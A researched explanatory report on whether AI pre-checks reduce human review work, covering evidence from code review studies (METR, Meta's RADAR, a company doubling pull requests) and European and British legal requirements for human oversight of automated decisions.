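In a clearer case from Ahuja's own study, an answer key listed a client as meeting the size thresholds for a category when its figures fell below all of them. Two models that had classified the client correctly lost marks, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja had a second program recompute the statistics and had every number in the text checked against the results. All of these checks passed because none of them tested the key itself. Ahuja found the error only by noticing that a result looked implausible.

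Formal proof is the strongest kind of exact check. In ordinary mathematical writing, authors skip steps and reviewers can miss gaps. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and Ye tested it on. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main results survived after repairs. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author instead writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions or earlier results.

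Cook, a consultant who writes about mathematics and software, argues that AI-written proofs are safe to use because the proof assistant will reject bad ones. The proof assistant could have a bug, but a faulty proof would have to exploit that particular bug to get through. Cook thinks it far more likely that people will set out to prove the wrong statement.

One misplaced word can turn an unproved conjecture into a trivial statement. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that for every number n, there is a number p such that p is larger than n, p is prime and p + 2 is prime. Suppose a language model translates it as "for every number n, there is a number p such that if p is larger than n and prime, then p + 2 is prime". This looks similar but is trivially true. If p is 4, which is not prime, the "if" part is false, so the statement holds whether or not p + 2 is prime. Lean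 would accept a proof of a line or two, and a careless reader might announce that the conjecture had been proved.

A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, including any assumptions the author has added and the definitions it uses, since a wrong definition of "prime" would do just as much damage. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, which the reviewer can skip. A theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove. This saves more work than a confidence score can, and no errors in the reasoning get through unless the checker has a bug. The remaining check requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language.

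For software that acts in the world, the statement must also describe the world accurately. Cook once looked into collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme. The software had been formally verified, but the guarantee assumed that two aircraft flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. Real aircraft don't fly like that, and no proof checker could have detected the problem, because the assumption was part of the statement it was checking.

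## Does total review work fall when AI also produces more?

A pre-check can shorten the review that each output needs while total review still grows, because AI also lets people produce more. The total is

review time = number of outputs × share sent to people × minutes per output sent.

If the number of outputs rises 2.09-fold and the share sent to people falls by 40%, people spend 25% more time on review (2.09 × 0.6 ≈ 1.25), assuming each review takes as long as before. To keep total review time unchanged, the share multiplied by the minutes per review would have to fall by 52%.

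More output also means more errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a software team makes 1,000 changes a year and a colleague spends 15 minutes reading each one. Of these changes, 2% have a serious fault, and the reader catches half of those. With AI, the team makes 2,090 changes of the same quality, and a pre-check exempts 40% of them from human review.

| | Before | Pre-check no better than chance | Good pre-check |
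|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,090 | 2,090 |
| Changes people read | 1,000 | 1,254 | 1,254 |
| Hours of reading | 250 | 314 | 314 |
| Faulty share of skipped changes | – | 2% | 0.5% |
| Escaped faults | 10 | 29 | 23 |

Even if a pre-check sent every faulty change to a reader, 21 faults would escape, because there are twice as many faults and readers still catch only half. Fewer would escape only if the AI introduced fewer faults or the pre-check got some of them fixed before a person looked.

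Software development is a good source of real figures because it has more automatic checks than most kinds of work and its tools record who reviewed what.

### What automatic checks can establish

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before someone merges it into the main code. Several programs check it first. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders over €50, and an AI writes code that also gives it on orders of exactly €50.

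The compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, accepts this code because it breaks none of the language's rules. Static analysis searches the code, without running it, for known kinds of mistake, such as a password left in a file, and "€50 or more" is not one of them.

Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests with orders of €20 and €80 would pass. A test with an order of exactly €50 would fail, but only if someone thought to include it and knew the right answer. If the AI also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Jarmak (2026) similarly warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a passing run may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters.

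An AI reviewer is a language model that reads the change and comments on it. Unlike the other checks, it could compare the code with the shop's request and notice the mistake. It could also miss the mistake, especially since language models tend to make the same errors, or object to correct code.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI found that some tests in the original version of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems for testing AI, were so specific that they could reject a correct fix. Someone therefore needs to look into failed tests.

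### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

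By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with coworkers in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold rise to AI. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

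The company also had more developers by then, so its total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the published percentages to the growth in volume gives the following rough counts per 100 early pull requests.

| | Before | After | Growth |
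|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 | 2.4× |
| With a reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 155 | 3.1× |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 | 14× |

(The last column of counts doesn't add up exactly because the percentages are rounded.)

Human review covered a smaller share of the code, but people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests. Nobody timed the reviews, so the change in total review time can only be estimated. If an approval without comment takes no time and a review with comments takes as long as before, total time rose by about two-thirds. If every human review takes as long as before, it rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the estimated increase per reviewer is between about 10% and 60%.

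The real figure could be outside that range. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which should take longer to read, but busy reviewers may also have read less closely. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

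He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth used to take more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank because a smaller share of its pull requests went through this kind of review.

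Visible errors did not rise suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although the number of these reversals per developer grew an estimated 1.4-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after accounting for their usual mix of the two. But a reversal happens only when somebody notices a problem, and the study had no data on incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

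Review has also thinned outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request, which could mean that the code improved or that people looked less closely.

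### From lines of code to releases

How much output has risen depends on what we count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but had a much smaller effect on the amount of finished software.

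| Measure | After adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Review work depends on the number of lines and pull requests, which can grow faster than the number of releases customers get. If the share of changes reviewed and the minutes per review stayed the same, review time would rise 2.5-fold for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release would take almost twice as much review time as before.

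Demirer and colleagues attribute the narrowing to people, who still have to review and release what AI writes. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.25. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, one stage would produce

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Review time sets a similar limit on how much AI can speed up a single job.

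The study didn't time any reviews, so it can't show that review is the tightest of these limits. Developers may also have put more changes into each release, and AI may write more lines to do the same thing. Either would widen the gap between the amount of code and the number of releases, even if no one waited for a reviewer.

### Do passing tests make review unnecessary?

If passing the tests were enough, a company could merge every change that passed and have people review only those that failed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human judgement.

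METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing attempts lacked adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, and in one the main function was still wrong.

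METR roughly estimated that the four passing attempts needed 26 minutes of repair each and that all 15 needed an average of 42, which implies about 48 minutes for each of the 11 that failed. The tests helped sort the attempts, since those that passed took about half as long to repair, but every attempt still needed human work. Four attempts are too few for a reliable average, and both projects have unusually high standards.

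In the second, larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written patches to those projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the benchmark. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

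Four maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half as many AI patches as passed the tests. But maintainers also disagree with each other. The four would have accepted 68% of 47 human patches that had already been merged into these projects. Measured against that rate, about half of the test-passing AI patches were acceptable.

Some rejections were for style or for not following the project's conventions. Others were for code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. So not all of the half that failed review contained escaped errors that would make software malfunction, though a maintainer who merged them would have had more work later.

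METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic tools they normally use, although they knew the patches had passed the tests.

There is less evidence on newer models. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, had more than 20 maintainers turn their own standards into grading criteria for a benchmark called FrontierCode. According to the blog Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, meeting the standard for merging on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. We can't use this score to estimate how much everyday code needs human review, because it comes from a company's own benchmark and the tasks were chosen to be difficult.

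Reviewers seem to have noticed the limits of tests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. For AI-written code, they relied less on test coverage and more on working through critical cases themselves, which 55.2% named as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human code. These are self-reports, however, and at the company He and colleagues studied, where most code was AI-written by the end, a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

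### AI reviewers add comments to read

An AI reviewer can save time by finding problems before a person does, but someone has to decide whether it is right. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. Only 13% said they use AI to decide which pull requests deserve their attention, the use that could remove whole reviews.

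Developers also spend time getting their own changes through review. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of the author's active time per change between sending it for review and submitting it. At that rate, a developer who went from 21 changes a month to 44 would spend about 23 more hours a month on this, not counting reviewers' time.

Field studies of AI reviewers disagree about whether they speed things up.

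| Study | Setting | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) | 238 practitioners with access to an AI reviewer | Average time to close a pull request rose from 5 h 52 min to 8 h 20 min |
| *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) | Randomised trial at Meta of AI patches that answer reviewers' comments | Reviewers looked at each change for 5.5% longer |
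| *DeputyDev* (2025) | Controlled test with over 200 engineers at the Indian company Tata 1mg | Review took less time per pull request and per line |

The first and last rows measure elapsed time, most of which may be waiting. Pull requests at Tata 1mg previously waited an average of 73 hours to be picked up, then spent another 82 in review. An AI that comments immediately can shorten that total even if the human reviewer works just as long. Tata 1mg also built the tool it was testing. A shorter review is an improvement only if it doesn't miss more defects.

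In the 2024 study, developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, so part of the extra time may have gone into improving the code. The study also reports faulty reviews and unnecessary corrections, and the effect varied between projects.

The Meta trial is the best evidence on human effort because it was randomised and recorded how long reviewers looked at each change. The AI wrote patches to help authors respond to comments, but reviewers also saw the patches and spent time on them. In a second trial, authors saw the patches but reviewers saw them only if they chose to open them, and the extra review time disappeared. A company may be able to avoid some of the added work by not showing every AI suggestion to everyone.

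### Automatic approval at Meta

Removing a human review saves more time than shortening it. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the lines in each human-submitted change rose by 105.9%. If each change took as long to read as before, Meta would have to cut the share of changes that people review by about a third to keep review time per developer level. If reading time grew in proportion to the number of lines, Meta would have to cut that share by about two-thirds.

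In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), who all work at Meta, describe RADAR, the company's system for approving code changes without a reviewer. A change written by an AI tool has to pass three checks.

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law, and any source of changes that Meta hasn't vetted.
2. A model trained on past changes estimates the risk of an incident in the live service. Only the safest half of changes from trusted AI tools qualify, and the safest fifth from others.
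3. A language model reads the change. It has to place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Some repetitive edits skip the last two checks because they follow an exact procedure that people have already approved. The default limit is stricter for code that people write, and only the safest 5% of changes qualify. Many of those changes still get a human review after they go live, which only postpones the work.

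RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues conclude that automation can reduce reviewers' workload without making the service less safe.

RADAR handles changes that were low-risk to begin with, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In an example from the paper, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. This selection alone could explain much of the difference in rates. The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including those it passed on to people.

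A fairer test would send a random share of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and count the faults they find. Meta's experts examined each incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is reassuring about those incidents, but it is hard to prove what a reviewer would have missed.

The time saved is also unclear. Median review time was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for human-reviewed ones, but review time includes waiting. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower, which is impossible, since a 100% fall would bring it to zero. The paper doesn't report how many minutes of human reading RADAR saved.

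We also can't tell from the 331,720 merged changes whether total review work fell. Meta lets some trusted AI tools merge up to 2,000 changes a day through RADAR, for jobs such as simplifying old code. If people had to read every change, Meta would probably produce fewer of them. Automatic approval can therefore increase output as well as reduce review, and some of the reviews it appears to save would never have taken place.

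### When more review is still a gain

More total review can still be worthwhile if the extra output is valuable enough. In the invented example with the good pre-check, the team reads for 64 more hours but makes 1,090 more changes, which is 3.5 minutes of reading per extra change. If each of the 13 additional escaped faults takes 10 hours to fix, repairs add more time than the reading does, and the total comes to about 11 minutes per extra change. Most useful changes are probably worth more than 11 minutes of work, so the team could reasonably accept the extra review time.

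*Beyond Code Generation* argues that if a person has to read every line, a company can't produce more code than its people can read, however fast the AI writes. It favours matching review to risk, with several independent checks for a dangerous change and far fewer for a documentation fix.

The extra pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied appear to be substantive. They were larger on average, and with AI use, new features per developer rose about 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. But the researchers couldn't tell how valuable those changes were, or whether the bugs were in old code or new AI-written code. The company's spending on one AI coding tool had reached $856 per developer a month, or roughly $19 per pull request.

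It is also uncertain how much working time AI saves before review begins. METR (2026) reports that in its earlier study, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer with AI tools in the first half of 2025. It started a new experiment that August, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI speeds developers up.

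The benefit also depends on whether anyone uses what AI helps to make. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may have had little value, or users may need more time to find them.

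## When does the law require a person to check anyway?

An organisation may have to keep its human reviewers even if its pre-check makes fewer errors than they do. European and British law requires a minimum of human involvement in some uses of software, mostly those that affect a person's health, job, credit or freedom. The minimum depends mainly on what is at stake for that person.

The rules below would not require a lawyer to re-check a notice period in a company's contract, or a programmer to read a colleague's code. Other rules may apply, as they do to the analysts who confirm every field in banks' know-your-customer checks.

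### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk. They include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

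- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The Act calls over-reliance "automation bias". Its definition is broad enough to cover both following a wrong flag and overlooking an error the software missed.

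Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. It doesn't set how many outputs a person must review or how long to spend on each. For some systems, oversight could mean that a person monitors the software and steps in when something looks wrong, without approving each output.

People may over-rely on AI even when they are aware of the risk, and this can be hard to detect from how they work, as the circuit-board experiment suggested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its users have been trained. An organisation would have to plant errors, or run a similar test, to learn whether those users catch any.

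### Two people for one kind of match

The Act sets a minimum number of checkers for one use, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a camera feed to a list of names. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's introductory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system.

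EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rest of Article 14 still applies when the rule is waived.

Article 14 does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. That could matter, because second checkers in the simulated chemical plant checked less often when they could see a reliable colleague's verdicts.

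### The new start dates

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026.

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, credit and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

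A system already on the market or in use by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring tool without ever having to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only checks quality unrelated to safety doesn't count. For example, AI that a factory uses only to look for scratches on a casing wouldn't fall under Article 14 as a safety component.

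### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), another European law, already applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

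An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and roughly explained how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

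The Court ruled that the score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome therefore depended on how banks behaved. The same score might not count as a decision if lenders often didn't follow it.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scores. They would require the bank to explain them, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated them.

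### A pre-check that reviewers nearly always follow

Suppose a lender's software checks 1,000 loan applications and flags 50 as too risky. Staff look at all 1,000, approve every unflagged application and make the final decision on the flagged ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flags followed | Flags overruled | Refused after a flag | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 49 | 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
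| Team B | 35 | 15 | 70% | 98.5% |

A flag from Team A's software leads to refusal in almost all cases, as a low SCHUFA score did, while Team B's staff overrule nearly a third of the flags. The overall rate of agreement between people and software is almost the same for both teams, so the lender should measure agreement on the flags that hurt applicants.

If the flag comes from an outside company, Team A's case closely resembles SCHUFA. If the lender runs its own software, the comparison is weaker, because the lender can explain both the flag and the refusal. The judgment doesn't settle that case, but Team A's lender would find it hard to deny that the flag played what the CJEU called a "determining role".

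A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff are careless. If 49 of the 50 flags are correct, a careful reviewer will follow 49 of them, and so will a careless one who rejects the wrong flag only because the mistake is obvious. A more accurate pre-check is therefore more likely to count as the decision-maker, even if the reviewers work just as hard. The lender could tell which kind of reviewer it has by hiding the flag on a random sample of applications, but good results might not change the legal answer if staff still refuse nearly everyone the software flags.

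### The British test

Britain made it easier to remove the human reviewer when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to predict things such as a person's health, reliability or behaviour.

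For most personal data, an organisation in the UK can now automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, describing this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". People then review only the decisions that someone contests.

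The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify. It applies a looser test to the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. This difference suggests that for everyone else, an unused opportunity to intervene is not enough.

The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the draft calls for meaningful human involvement in every decision, so spot checks aren't sufficient. If software rejects 800 job applicants and staff review an audit sample of 65, at least 735 of the rejections are still solely automated. The rules on solely automated decisions still apply to those rejections, even if the audit shows that the software works well. The draft could still change before the final version,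 which Edwin Coe expects later in 2026, followed by a statutory code (*AI and recruitment*).

Many employers seem unaware that their recruitment software is making decisions without human involvement. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many of those using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". If software removes candidates before anyone reads their applications, no person takes part in those rejections, even if the company interviews everyone on the shortlist and thinks of the process as human.

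### Software that works without a clinician

Medical regulators can allow software to work unattended for a particular purpose. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A worker in a family doctor's clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, without a clinician having to interpret the photographs.

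The FDA's main evidence was a study of 900 patients, in which the software had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5% for disease that was more than mild. It missed about one in eight patients who had such disease. A missed case can be caught at the next yearly test, and for a patient who rarely sees an eye specialist, the alternative may be no test at all. The FDA examined the software before its release, so a person does not have to examine each result. Laboratory standards for automatic release work similarly.

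A programme that cleared mammograms without a human reader would usually replace one or two radiologists, so a missed cancer would have worse consequences. In the United States, federal rules require every mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the images, which rules out a report based on software alone. Germany's screening programme requires two doctors to read each examination.

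The AI Act doesn't require a radiologist to read every mammogram, but data protection law may. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives a hospital's automatic sorting of patients by predicted urgency as an example of automated decision-making. By that reasoning, automatically clearing a woman's mammogram would probably count too, since it determines whether she has further tests.

Mammograms are health data, for which both the GDPR and British law set stricter conditions. A programme would need either each woman's explicit consent or a legal basis grounded in substantial public interest. If it relied on consent, it would still need readers for women who refused.

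A programme would therefore need more than a good trial result before its radiologists could stop reading low-risk mammograms. This problem did not arise in AITIC, because two radiologists also read every image that the software cleared.

### Does required oversight correct anything?

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people often can't do what these policies expect. An agency can then use the promise of oversight to justify a faulty system, while the agency and the company that sold the system avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

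The experiments on inattentive checkers only partly support the first part of this argument, because even the less careful reviewers corrected some of the machine's errors. But Green's point about legitimacy doesn't require reviewers to miss every error. If the public accepts a benefits algorithm only because an official signs each decision, and the official corrects few of its errors, the signature makes the system look safer than it is.

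Green proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This would make it harder to add a reviewer just for appearance. But the process would take time, and a test done before adoption could miss reviewers who become less careful after a year of seeing few errors.

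Defenders of required oversight can reply that a reviewer does more than catch errors. A named official has to answer for the decision, and someone who loses a benefit or a loan has a person to appeal to. The appeal can also bring in facts the software never had, such as what a misread payslip actually said or that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. This defence is stronger if the official has the time and authority to change the result, because an official without them mostly serves as someone to blame.

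Appeals don't require a person to check every decision first, and they can correct each error with much less work. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If officials review every refusal and notice half of the mistakes, they correct 25, or one for every 40 reviews. If only 50 people appeal, 10 of them wrongly refused, and officials correct 9 of those refusals, that is one for every five or six reviews. But 41 people remain wrongly refused, 40 of them because they never appealed.
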